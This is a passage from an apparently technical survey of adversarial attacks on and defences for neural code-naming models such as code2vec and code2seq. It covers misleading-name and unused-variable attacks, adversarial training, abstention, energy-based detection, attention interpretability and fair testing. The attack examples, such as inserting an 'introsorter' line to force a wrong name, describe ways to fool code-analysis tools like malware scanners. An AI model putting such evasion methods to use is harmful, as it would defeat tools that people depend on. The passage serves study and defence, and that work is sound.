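Suppose the model gives reverseArray a probability of 77% for the original array-reversing method, 60% after one renaming and 5% after another. The losses are 0.26, 0.51 and 3.00. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the original method, 0.26, while adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the largest loss, 3.00. The changed model may then be vulnerable to another name, so the search for the most damaging renaming has to start again.

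Finding the worst version of every method would take too long, so Yefet and colleagues ran a single step of DAMP's search and added the loss on the resulting method to the ordinary loss. Even this made training about three times slower. They also tried a variant that takes less compute, in which they fine-tuned a fully trained model for one more pass through the training data, using only adversarial versions.

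The table compares all of these on code2vec. Robustness is for non-targeted attacks.

| Defence | F1 when not under attack | Robustness to renaming (%) | Robustness to an unused variable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 22.83 |
| Hide all variables, no retraining | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.73 |
| Train without variables | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 99.33 |
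| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59 | 31.07 |
| Train with the 100,000 most common names | 98.99 | 2.61 | 19.64 |
| Train with the 10,000 most common names | 92.66 | 6.56 | 31.13 |

The test includes only methods that the undefended model named correctly, so that model automatically scores 100. This puts retrained models at a disadvantage, because correctly naming methods that the original got wrong doesn't raise their score. The version trained with 100,000 names and no other change lost about one point, which suggests that retraining alone lowers the score only slightly on this test. Most of the five points lost through adversarial training are therefore probably due to the defence.

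Restricting the vocabulary was meant to remove rare names, whose embeddings may be unreliable because they appear rarely in the training data. The restriction hardly helped, evidently because an attacker can find enough misleading names among the common ones.

Training without variable names recovered about half of the 20 points that the model lost when a guard hid them. It also gives complete protection against renaming, because programs that differ only in variable names become the same input. The 100% protection against adding an unused variable is harder to justify in principle. The declaration still adds path-contexts to the method, with UNK as the name and int still visible, and these could take attention from the other path-contexts.

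Outlier detection scored higher than adversarial training on both F1 and robustness to renaming, but the detector was hidden from the attacker. An adversarially trained model has no separate part to hide, so its 68.80% robustness is the more dependable figure, although a longer search than DAMP's might lower it.

Fine-tuning was a surprisingly weak defence, and Yefet and colleagues do not explain why. It made one attack easier. Adding an unused variable to make the model predict `run` failed in 77.63% of methods without a defence, but in only 56.64% after fine-tuning.

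### Training against other rewrites

DAMP changes one name, so training against it mainly protects against misleading names. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* extends adversarial training to eight rewrites, including renaming, adding log lines and wrapping the whole method in a try/catch statement. An attacker can apply these rewrites in sequences of *k*.

Training against every sequence of five rewrites would require 32,768 rewritten versions of each method. The researchers instead trained with one rewrite at a time and checked whether the model also resisted longer sequences. To save more time, they applied the rewrites before training began and left a blank where each new name or message would go. During training, they only had to use gradients to choose the most damaging words for the blanks and then the most damaging rewrite.

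They tested code2seq and a recurrent network that treats code as a sequence of subtokens. They used two Java and two Python collections, training on 150,000 methods from each. For comparison, they also tried data augmentation, which adds a randomly rewritten copy of each method to the training data. The table shows F1 on the original test methods, and then after the most damaging single rewrite the search found.

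| Model and collection | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Java-Small | 37.8 → 23.3 | 38.8 → 27.8 | 40.7 → 32.0 |
| Recurrent, CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 → 17.2 | 32.6 → 21.4 | 37.8 → 32.8 |
| Recurrent, CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 → 16.2 | 29.8 → 20.9 | 36.2 → 32.2 |
| Recurrent, Py150 | 34.3 → 22.0 | 33.7 → 24.0 | 41.8 → 37.1 |
| Code2seq, Java-Small | 41.4 → 24.6 | 42.3 → 23.4 | 43.6 → 31.6 |
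| Code2seq, CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 → 19.6 | 39.4 → 19.7 | 40.6 → 27.5 |
| Code2seq, CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 → 21.0 | 36.8 → 20.8 | 37.3 → 23.8 |
| Code2seq, Py150 | 39.7 → 23.7 | 39.7 → 24.4 | 40.2 → 29.5 |

Adversarial training raised F1 under attack by about 14 points on average for the recurrent network and 6 for code2seq. Training on randomly edited copies of programs helped the recurrent network somewhat and code2seq hardly at all. So for code2seq, it matters that training includes the most damaging edits.

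The defence raised F1 on the original methods in seven of the eight cases and lowered it by 0.1 in the other. The gains may have come from the rewritten methods serving as extra training data, since the models had only 150,000 methods to train on. In the DAMP experiment, code2vec had about 100 times as many, and adversarial training lowered its F1. The gains on small collections may therefore not carry over to large ones.

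Adversarial training with one rewrite also helped against sequences of five. On CodeSearchNet Java, the normally trained recurrent network's score fell from 32.3 to 9.8 after the most damaging sequence found, while the adversarially trained network's score fell from 37.8 to 29.7.

Code2seq remained much more vulnerable than the recurrent network after adversarial training. A single rewrite lowered its F1 by 11 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 9 for the recurrent network. The researchers suspect this is because code2seq uses paths through the syntax tree, and one rewrite can change several paths at once. Code2vec has the same weakness, but they did not test it.

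The test attacks used the same eight rewrites as the training, so the results don't show how well the trained models would resist others, such as swapping independent statements. A developer who wants protection against a particular rewrite has to include it in training or test it separately.

### Learning to manage without variable names

A model can fail without any attack if programmers choose unexpected names. *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec* (Compton, Frank and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recursive factorial method. Code2vec predicts `factorial` with a probability of 47.73% when the parameter is called `n`, but `getTotal` with a probability of 84.21% when it is called `total`. In another method, mistyping `done` as `don` makes the model predict `createMessage`.

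Their remedy resembles training without variables. They replaced all variable names in the training data, including parameters and fields, with random strings such as FDGHSXJF. These strings are not in the vocabulary, so code2vec receives UNK instead, but it can still use literal values and the names of called methods. Another version replaced the names with labels that give each variable's role and type, such as param_string_1.

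The renaming tool failed on some files, which reduced the training data from about 15.3 million methods to 13.7 million. Another model was trained on 13.7 million unchanged methods to check that the smaller dataset did not explain the results. The table shows F1 on test methods with their original names and with random ones.

| Training data | Original test names | Random test names |
|---|---|---|
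| Original names, 15.3 million methods | 43.3 | 34.3 |
| Original names, 13.7 million methods | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Random names, 13.7 million methods | 38.4 | 38.6 |

The model trained on random names scores almost the same whether or not the test methods have informative names, but this training lowers its score on ordinary code by almost five points. The version trained with type labels is about as accurate, with an F1 of 38.9 on test methods labelled the same way.

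Some of the accuracy loss is unavoidable, because a getter's name depends on the field it returns. Hiding local variables but leaving fields visible might preserve more accuracy, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

The four scores also give a rough idea of when the defence is worthwhile. Suppose a share *s* of the methods that a user wants to name have uninformative variable names. If F1 is treated as a simple average, the two models do equally well when

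$$43.3(1-s) + 34.3s = 38.4(1-s) + 38.6s$$

This gives *s* ≈ 0.53. Someone who works mostly with decompiled or obfuscated code would be better off with the model trained on random names. For a typical company's source code, the ordinary model would probably be more accurate. The comparison would change if the names were misleading, since misleading names can do more harm than random strings.

Training on random variable names gives a weaker guarantee than hiding the names when the model is in use. The vocabulary still contains words that occur as method names, such as sort, and if an attacker gives a variable one of these names, the model may treat it as evidence. The scores of 38.4 and 38.6 show that this rarely matters for ordinary names, but Compton and colleagues did not search for damaging ones. Replacing variable names with UNK before each prediction would prevent this.

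A defence that makes a model less accurate at predicting names can still improve its results on other tasks. Compton and colleagues used each model's code vectors to classify whole Java files and scored the results with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. When the vectors came from the model trained on random names, kappa rose from 0.699 to 0.758 for sorting 182 files by kind of algorithm, but fell from 0.261 to 0.200 for identifying the programmer, where variable names are useful evidence.

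Compton and colleagues suggest that future work try hiding only half of the variables during training. A model might then use good names without depending on them.

### Declining to answer

All the defences so far make the model give a name for every method. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* lets the model decline to answer, and combines this with adversarial training and a smaller input. Its experiments test the prediction of types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether an expression is a string or a number, not the prediction of names.

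To make abstention possible, the researchers add an extra answer, "abstain", to the list of types. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct type and $p_{\text{abs}}$ the probability of abstaining, the loss is

$$-\log(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abs}})$$

Suppose *o* is 1 and the model can't distinguish whether an expression is a string or a number. If it gives each a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it gives each 5% and puts the remaining 90% on abstaining, the loss is −log(0.95), or 0.05. With *o* fixed at 1, the model could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining. Training therefore starts with a high value of *o*, which rewards correct answers more, and gradually lowers it. After training, the model answers only when $p_{\text{abs}}$ is below a chosen threshold.

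One defence shrinks the model's input so that an attacker has fewer ways to change the output. The model represents a program as a graph whose edges carry information. The defence uses gradients to find the parts of the program that matter for a prediction, then keeps the smallest set of edges that connects those parts to the place where the model must predict a type. Edits elsewhere in the program can no longer affect the prediction.

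The procedure then repeats. One model makes the predictions it can make with enough confidence, these are added to the program as extra information, and another model is trained to handle some of the remaining cases. Once no further model can make any prediction with enough confidence, a final model handles the rest if the user needs a prediction for every case.

Adversarial training alone helped little. For a gated graph network, it raised robustness from 52.1% to 57.9%, while the full combination raised it to 67.0%. The combination also raised accuracy on unchanged programs from 86.7% to 87.7%. The robustness figures are percentages of all examples, including those the model got wrong before any edit. Dividing them by accuracy shows that about 60% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the edits with ordinary training, and about 76% with the combination.

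When the models could abstain, a graph version of a transformer was 99.93% accurate on the cases it answered and had a robustness of 99.98%. However, it answered only about 30% of cases, and abstaining counts as a success in the robustness score. Of the cases it had answered correctly before any edits, 90% kept the right answer under every edit tried, and edits made it abstain in the other 10%. Edits made the gated graph network abstain in about 24% of the cases it had answered correctly. An attacker can therefore often prevent an answer, even if forcing a wrong one is very hard.

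The attack tried up to 1,300 edited versions of each example but chose the edits at random instead of using gradients, so a guided search might find more failures. Training ten models one after another takes about ten times as long as training one.

The method may be less successful for names. The type experiments had only nine possible answers, including one for all other types, and a compiler could determine the correct one. A naming model cannot always distinguish getUser from fetchUser, so it would have to abstain very often to avoid errors, unless its training accepted both names. The allowed edits also differ, because changing the number 2 to 7 leaves its type the same but can change what a method does and therefore what its name should be.

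### Recognising unfamiliar code

A separate detector can also decide when to withhold an answer. The detectors tested on CodeS often failed to notice unusual code that solved a familiar problem. Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, proposes a score called energy, calculated from the numbers that the model produces just before the softmax:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

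Here $f_i(x)$ is the model's score for the name *i*, and *T* is a constant, set to 1 in this example. Suppose a model has only two names to choose from. Scores of 8 and 6 give the top name a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 2 and 0, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. But the energy is −8.13 in the first case and −2.13 in the second. A high energy means that none of the names fits well, which the probabilities alone don't show.

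Bui uses energy either as a score for a model that has already been trained or as part of training. In the second case, the model also receives unlabelled code from another source, and the loss pushes the energy of ordinary examples down and that of the other code up.

For the naming task, the ordinary examples were 700,000 methods from Java-Small, and the unfamiliar ones were 700,000 Java samples from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. The table gives code2vec's AUC-ROC, the measure used above for the CodeS detectors. Random guessing would score 50%.

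| Score | AUC-ROC (%) |
|---|---|
| MSP, the highest softmax probability | 36.98 |
| Mahalanobis | 39.94 |
| ODIN | 53.08 |
| Energy, ordinary training | 67.35 |
| Energy, with unfamiliar code in training | 95.32 |

Adding unfamiliar code to the training data reduced the share of ordinary methods wrongly flagged from 73.58% to 6.39%, with thresholds set to catch 95% of the CodeNet samples. It had little effect on naming. Code2vec's F1 rose from 27.49 to 28.83, and the other four models' scores changed by less than 1.3 points.

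The 95.32% figure is probably too optimistic for other unfamiliar code, because the CodeNet samples in the test came from the same source as those in training. The model may have learned to recognise solutions to programming problems rather than unfamiliar code in general. A fairer test would train it with CodeNet and then give it code from elsewhere, such as a company that uses different libraries. The scores for the older detectors also need checking, since several are identical for different models.

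Bui also used energy to decide which predictions to keep. A network called TreeCaps, which works on syntax trees, flagged 64% of the Java-Small test methods as unfamiliar. F1 was 74.38 on the methods that remained, compared with 44.34 after removing the same share at random. Energy separated easier methods from harder ones, but left almost two thirds of the methods without a name. Bui gives the starting F1 as 39.86 in this experiment and 47.01 elsewhere, so the comparison with random removal is more reliable than the reported rise from 39.86.

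Training with unfamiliar code also made predictions more stable. The share of code2vec's predictions that changed after renaming a variable fell from 24.40% to 20.59%, and it fell by a similar amount or more for most other rewrites. The rewrites were made at random, without searching for damaging names. Bui did not report whether the energy score could identify the rewritten methods. It might miss a successful attack, because a misleading name that gives one wrong answer a very high score can also lower the energy and make the method look familiar.

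### Adjusting probabilities

Abstaining works better if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the names to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. One common way to calibrate a trained model is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same constant *T* before the softmax. Developers choose *T* using methods whose real names they know. The scaling doesn't change the order of the names, so it doesn't affect F1, but a *T* above 1 makes the model less confident.

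For the array-reversing method, reverseArray is 4.25 times as probable as reverse. With *T* = 2, the ratio falls to the square root of 4.25, or about 2.1.

Calibration on ordinary code doesn't protect against attacks. DAMP made code2vec predict `contains` for a sorting method with a probability of 99.97%. If one other name had all the remaining probability, a temperature *T* of 2 would lower this only to 98.3%, which would still pass most thresholds. A larger *T* would push more such predictions below the threshold, but also many correct ones. Under distribution shift, the relation between probability and accuracy may change, so developers would have to measure it again on code from the new project.

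### Proving that no allowed edit works

Certification aims to prove what a failed attack cannot: that no allowed edit changes the prediction for a particular method.

If only one variable is renamed and the list of allowed names has 100,000 entries, it is possible to run code2vec on every version of the method. If the prediction never changes, this proves that code2vec is robust on that method to any renaming of that variable within the list. Renaming two variables together gives up to 10 billion combinations, and three give up to 10^15, so the check soon becomes impractical. The reduced inputs in *Adversarial Robustness for Code* can make it feasible again in some cases, because fewer of the remaining names can affect the prediction.

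Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, layer by layer, without trying every combination of allowed edits. If the lowest possible score for the right name is above the highest possible score for every other name, no allowed edit can change the prediction.

The ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Suppose a variable may be called array, with embedding (1, 0), or temp, with embedding (0.2, 0.1). The first number then ranges from 0.2 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.1, so the ranges also include (0.2, 0), which is neither name's embedding. A large vocabulary makes the ranges far wider. Attention widens them too. In the earlier example with eleven path-contexts, a score somewhere between 1 and 6 could give one of them any weight from 0.09 to 0.94.

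In 2020, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* called certifying realistic networks an open problem. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* notes that even for images, guarantees at the time covered only networks with fewer than 90,000 parameters. Code2vec has about 350 million. Hiding all variable names is still the simplest way to guarantee robustness to renaming, because it requires no calculation about the network.

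### Choosing a defence

The F1 figures of 80, 98, 90 and 95 in this table refer to the DAMP test, where the undefended model scores 100.

| Defence | What it needs | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all variables | A tool that finds variables; no retraining | Any renaming of variables | F1 falls to 80 |
| Outlier detection | The model's embeddings and a tuned threshold | Unusual names from an attacker who doesn't know the guard | F1 falls to 98 |
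| Train without variables | Retraining, and hiding names during use | Any renaming of variables | F1 falls to 90 |
| Train on random names | Retraining on renamed code | Uninformative names; no guarantee against chosen ones | F1 falls from 43.3 to 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | Retraining with an attack included | Mainly the kinds of edit used in training | About three times the training time with DAMP; F1 falls to 95 there but usually rises on smaller collections |
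| Abstention with adversarial training and a smaller input | Several models trained in turn | Many edits, tested only for types | No answer in about 70% of cases at the strictest setting |
| Energy with unfamiliar code in training | Retraining with code from another source | Code similar to that source | Little change in F1, but many methods may get no name |
| Temperature scaling | Methods with known names | Overconfidence on similar code | No change in F1; no protection from attacks |
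| Certification | A complete check or a proof for each method | Every edit in a stated set | Impractical for large networks and many edits |

A company that wants names for its own code has little reason to give up ten points of F1 for protection against renaming attacks. It would gain more from training the model further on its own projects. For a tool that examines code from strangers, such as a malware scanner, hiding the names from the model may be worth the lower F1. The people who write that code have a reason to mislead the tool and can find out which defence it uses.

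## What people can conclude from testing their own examples

Researchers score naming models on thousands of methods, but most other people type in one or two and look at the answer. Code2vec makes this easy with an online demonstration and a released program, whose manual mode shows attention scores as well as names. According to Alon and colleagues, the program considers the ten best-scoring names from up to 261,245. An option prints the code vector, so a user can check whether an edit changed it even when the top name stayed the same.

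### Why custom examples are a biased sample

To estimate how well a model names a company's code, someone would have to test it on methods drawn at random from that code. People choose custom examples by writing whatever they think of. These examples are usually short, but this alone doesn't make them unusual, because the average method in code2vec's data has seven lines. Alon and colleagues say the examples in their paper are longer than that.

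Custom examples differ from real methods more in content than in length. Real methods depend on the code around them. The libgdx method shouldRender uses a field called renderRequested and calls isContinuous, and both of those names help the model predict the method's name. A custom example is normally self-contained, such as a prime-number test that can be pasted in without the rest of a class. Its author is thinking about the operation rather than future readers, so the names are often f, x and foo. Calling a parameter x or foo matters because the model relies heavily on parameter names, whereas calling the method f does no harm because the model never receives the name it has to predict.

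The examples people choose can make a model look better or worse than it is. Textbook algorithms may be unusually easy, since public code contains many copies of them with the standard variable names. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) describes an experiment on human readers that avoided such algorithms because the participants might have recognised them. People who test a model also enjoy writing trick questions, which are harder than average and can make the model look worse.

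People also choose which results to share. If each custom example has a 10% chance of producing a ridiculous name, someone who tries 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one, and will show that one to colleagues. Researchers also select their examples. The code2vec paper's illustrations include methods that the model named accurately even though the name did not appear in the body. Such methods illustrate the model well but aren't typical of its results.

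### One absurd answer and one good answer

Here is a method that sorts an array by swapping neighbours until none are in the wrong order:

```java
void f(int[] unsorted) {
    boolean swapped = true;
    while (swapped) {
        swapped = false;
        for (int i = 0; i < unsorted.length - 1; i++) {
            if (unsorted[i] > unsorted[i + 1]) {
                int temp = unsorted[i];
                unsorted[i] = unsorted[i + 1];
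                unsorted[i + 1] = temp;
                swapped = true;
            }
        }
    }
}
```

The table gives three sets of names for its variables. The predictions in the last row are hypothetical.

| Variable | Helpful names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The array | unsorted | v1 | haystack |
| The flag | swapped | v2 | found |
| The counter | i | v3 | position |
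| The temporary value | temp | v4 | needle |
| Hypothetical prediction | sort, 96% | swap, 38% | contains, 91% |

Someone who tries only the misleading version gets contains for a method that sorts, and may decide that the model is useless. But a model's average score on real code is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$$

where *p(x)* is how often the method *x* occurs in that code and *s(x)* is the model's score on it. Hardly anyone writes a sorting method with variables called haystack and needle, so *p(x)* is close to zero and the absurd answer has almost no effect on the average. Even a wrong answer on an ordinary method would prove little, because a model with a subtoken F1 of 58.4 makes many mistakes and can still be useful.

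Someone who tries only the version with helpful variable names gets sort, and may decide that the model understands sorting. A Technion web page about code2vec similarly argues that a model must understand what a method does to predict its name accurately. The deletion experiments contradict this, since code2vec still predicted onCreate from a few meaningless fragments of the method. In the sorting example, the model may have learned only that variables called unsorted and swapped tend to occur in methods called sort. It may also have seen this well-known algorithm many times in training.

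A correct prediction is much better evidence that a model understands code when the variable names are misleading. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the prediction is under one explanation than under another. Suppose one imaginary model relies on operations and another relies on variable names. If, with helpful names, the first predicts `sort` 95% of the time and the second 90%, then a prediction of `sort` favours the operations explanation by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the figures with misleading names are 80% and 5%, the same prediction favours it by a factor of 16.

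Testing all three versions is more informative than testing any one. If the model predicts `sort` with helpful and neutral names but `contains` with misleading ones, it can use the rest of the code, but the misleading names have more influence on its prediction. If it also fails with neutral names, its correct prediction probably depended on the helpful ones. If it predicts `sort` every time, these particular names didn't change its prediction, but others might, as `upperhexdigits` did when an attacker added it to a similar method.

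### Reading the percentages

The softmax calculates the percentage beside a name by comparing its score only with those of the other names the model knows. The top percentage can therefore be high even when none of the names fits, so it is different from the chance that the name is right. If the other 261,244 names all have the same score, the best name gets 99% when its score is about 17 higher.

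A short list of names can inflate the percentages further. Suppose the ten best names hold 20% of the total probability and the best one holds 10%. If a program rescales those ten probabilities to add up to 100%, it will display 50% for the best name. Users therefore need to know whether a program calculates percentages over all the names or only the ones it lists.

### What attention weights leave out

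In their slides, Alon and colleagues say that attention "provides interpretability", but in their paper they more cautiously call the model partially interpretable. The display shows path-contexts as lines between pairs of tokens, with thicker lines for those that have more weight. Even an accurate display does not show the syntax along each path.

A more basic problem is that a large weight does not mean a large effect on the choice of name. The score of a name *y* is a sum over path-contexts:

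$$v \cdot t_y = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\tilde{c}_i \cdot t_y)$$

Each term multiplies the attention weight $\alpha_i$ by how strongly the path-context supports a particular name. In this invented example, the model chooses between `sort` and `contains`.

| Path-context | Attention weight | Support for sort | Support for contains | Effect on sort's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | −0.6 |
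| C | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | +1.5 |

The name `sort` wins by 0.9. The display would highlight A, which supports both names equally. C gets the least attention but decides the result. Removing C raises the weights of A and B to 0.67 and 0.33, and `contains` then wins by 0.67, whereas `sort` would still win without A.

The path-context with the largest attention weight is often enough to predict much of the name, so attention is a useful hint about where to look. But to find out whether a token matters, someone has to change it and run the model again.

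### Comparing model attention with developers' attention

An attention display is persuasive when it highlights the code a programmer would have looked at. In *Thinking Like a Developer*, Pradel and Paltenghi (2023) describe a 2021 study that measured how often this happens. They blurred the bodies of 250 Java methods and asked 91 people to name them. Moving the mouse over the code briefly made a few tokens readable, which gave 1,508 records of where people looked.

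They compared these records with two naming models, the convolutional network that Allamanis and colleagues published in 2016 and a transformer from 2020. Both have regular attention, which weights the input, and copy attention, which picks words from the body to copy into the name. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' attention and human attention.

| Model and type of attention | All methods | Methods where the model's F1 was at least 0.5 |
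|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

In *Thinking Like a Developer*, copy attention resembled human attention fairly well, but regular attention mostly did not. The models also mostly ignored text in quotation marks, which was important to people. The study did not include code2vec, which cannot copy words into a name. Its attention therefore has more in common with regular attention, so the higher correlations for copy attention are no reason to trust code2vec's attention display.

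Pradel and Paltenghi conclude that more human-like predictions are more accurate. The table is consistent with this, but some methods being easy to name could also explain it. If a method's body contains the words of its name, people look at those words, the model gives them weight, and it predicts the name correctly.

People do not agree perfectly with one another either. In *Where to Look When Repairing Code* (2023), which studied bug fixing, two models' attention correlated with developers' attention at 0.35 and 0.44, compared with 0.56 between developers. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) finds that neural models tend to give the names of called methods more attention than people do, judging by their eye movements. After further training on eye-tracking data, a transformer predicted where people look about as well as one person's gaze matches the group's.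 The paper says only that such a model might also give more human-like answers, so a human-looking attention map is not yet evidence of human-like reasoning.

### Explaining a prediction by changing the code

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, found that programmers often preferred attention maps produced by perturbation, which means changing the input and measuring how the output responds. A counterfactual explanation also involves a change to the input, in this case a small edit that would have led the model to a different answer.

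*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for a counterfactual edit. The model's prediction must change, the right answer must change, and the edited code must look like code from the training distribution. An adversarial example meets the first condition but not the second, because the right answer stays the same, and it doesn't have to meet the third.

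In the array-reversing method, replacing `array.length - index - 1` with `index` makes the method copy the array instead. If the prediction changes from `reverseArray` to `copyArray`, the model has responded correctly to the change in the operation. If the prediction stays the same, something else in the method was enough to produce it. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` doesn't change what the method does, so if the prediction changes, the edit has exposed a weakness.

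Cito and colleagues find natural edits by hiding a few tokens and having a language model suggest plausible replacements. They start with single tokens and try larger combinations when no single replacement changes the prediction. If a name occurs several times, they change it everywhere. They tested this on three code-review models at Facebook, including one that predicts whether a change will slow a program down. For one such warning, they found that the model would not have given it if the programmer had called genSimple instead of genHandle. This pointed to one call as the likely cause, so the programmer could ignore the rest of the change.

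Three engineers and researchers judged 30 predictions with these explanations. They found the explanations useful for 25 of the predictions and correctly judged whether the model was right for 26. The study was small and did not test how well they would have done without explanations. An unreasonable explanation was often the clearest sign of a wrong prediction. One participant warned that a reasonable explanation could cause confirmation bias. A plausible attention display carries the same risk.

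The algorithm cannot check whether the right answer has changed, because it has no access to the right answer. It relies on the assumption that the model is usually accurate on natural code. Someone who edits a method by hand can judge whether the right answer has changed, which is an advantage of careful manual testing.

### Misleading names also fool people

Like the models, people rely on names as a shortcut when they read code. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*, point out that developers use names to avoid the effort of running code in their heads. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers found a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared when they only had to find a syntax error.

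Avidan and Feitelson gave people nearly the same task as a naming model. Nine professional developers had to explain what six Java methods did, with each method's name replaced by xxx. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names. The others started with single letters in place of those names, then saw the names of the parameters and local variables in two stages. Good names helped a lot with a method that reverses part of an array, which developers took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand with the original names and 7 to 19 minutes when they started with letters.

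Bad names had the opposite effect. One method replaces individual characters in a text, using two lists of characters called searchChars and replaceChars. Of the four developers who saw these names, three initially thought that the method replaced one whole string with another, and two never changed their minds. Everyone who started with letters got it right. In another method, a variable called targetString held a number. Of the developers who saw the original names, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while those who started with letters all succeeded.

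The groups were tiny, and the developers who started with letters saw the real names later. They may have done better because they had already studied the operations, not because they lacked names. Still, the names came from widely used libraries and were not invented to mislead anyone. Avidan and Feitelson had not realised how bad the names were when they chose the methods.

If a competent developer would make the same mistake as a model, the test shows that the code is badly named. But a developer can correct the mistake by tracing what the code does, as one of the three did. An unused variable called introsorter probably wouldn't persuade many developers that a method that reverses an array sorts it, but none of these experiments tested this.

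The experiment also shows why one exact name is a poor standard for a custom example. None of the developers suggested the original name for the method indexOfAny, though one suggested indexOfFirstOccurrence. Avidan and Feitelson cite earlier research in which two people chose the same word for the same thing less than 20% of the time.

### Which conclusions the 2018 warning rules out

Alon and colleagues' warning about confusing, unlikely examples is a good objection to estimating average accuracy from an odd example. The sorting method with haystack and needle is no more informative about typical GitHub code than one carefully chosen success.

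The warning is less persuasive when someone needs names for unusual code. A teacher whose students call everything a, b and c has real code that differs from popular GitHub projects. If code2vec names that code badly, it is inaccurate for that teacher, however well it does elsewhere. Measuring this requires a sample of the students' programs, rather than code from GitHub or examples the teacher makes up.

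An attacker chooses the input, so how often an example occurs naturally doesn't matter for security. The code released with *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* includes a suggestion that readers add the `introsorter` line to the examples in the public demo to get the prediction `sort`. One success proves that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary code would cause the same error.

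A person testing a model has to decide whether to estimate its accuracy or look for failures. A single example is almost useless for estimating accuracy, which requires a representative sample. Finding failures requires a deliberate search, but one wrong prediction is enough to show that the model can fail.

### How to run a fair test

1. Write down the question and the acceptable answers before running the model. A question might be whether code2vec still recognises sorting when the variable names suggest searching, with sort, sortArray and bubbleSort all counting as correct. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to excuse a favourite model or to reject a reasonable synonym.

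2. Run the unchanged method first, then change one thing at a time. If someone renames a variable and also adds a log line, a new prediction could come from either edit. Compile both versions and run them on the same inputs to check that they behave alike. It also helps to run the original twice, in case the answer varies without any edit.

3. Include a version with neutral names, and try more than one set of them. Single letters are not completely neutral. In a survey reported in *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017), people strongly associated certain letters with particular types and meanings. With code2vec, random strings outside the vocabulary all become UNK, which makes different variables look the same. If v1, a random string and a single letter all lead to the same prediction, the choice of neutral name probably doesn't matter.

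4. Try many methods and keep every result. If a model is right on 60% of a random sample of 50 methods, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 400 methods, it is about 5. Finding no failures in 50 methods still leaves room for a true failure rate of about 6%. Use the same methods for every set of names, and count how many predictions change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

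5. Compare the results with real code that the model did not train on, preferably from the project where it will be used. Draw the methods at random and score them in the same way. Suppose a model gives acceptable names for 60% of these methods and 20% of the custom ones. The custom examples are then harder than the user's ordinary work, and 60% is the better guide to how useful the model will be. Report getters and setters separately, because a large number of them can hide poor results on the methods that are hard to name.

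People can also ask a few colleagues to name the same method bodies, with the methods' real names hidden. If the colleagues also call the misleading version of the sorting method `contains` after a quick look, its variable names probably caused the mistake. If they all call it `sort`, the mistake is a weakness of the model.
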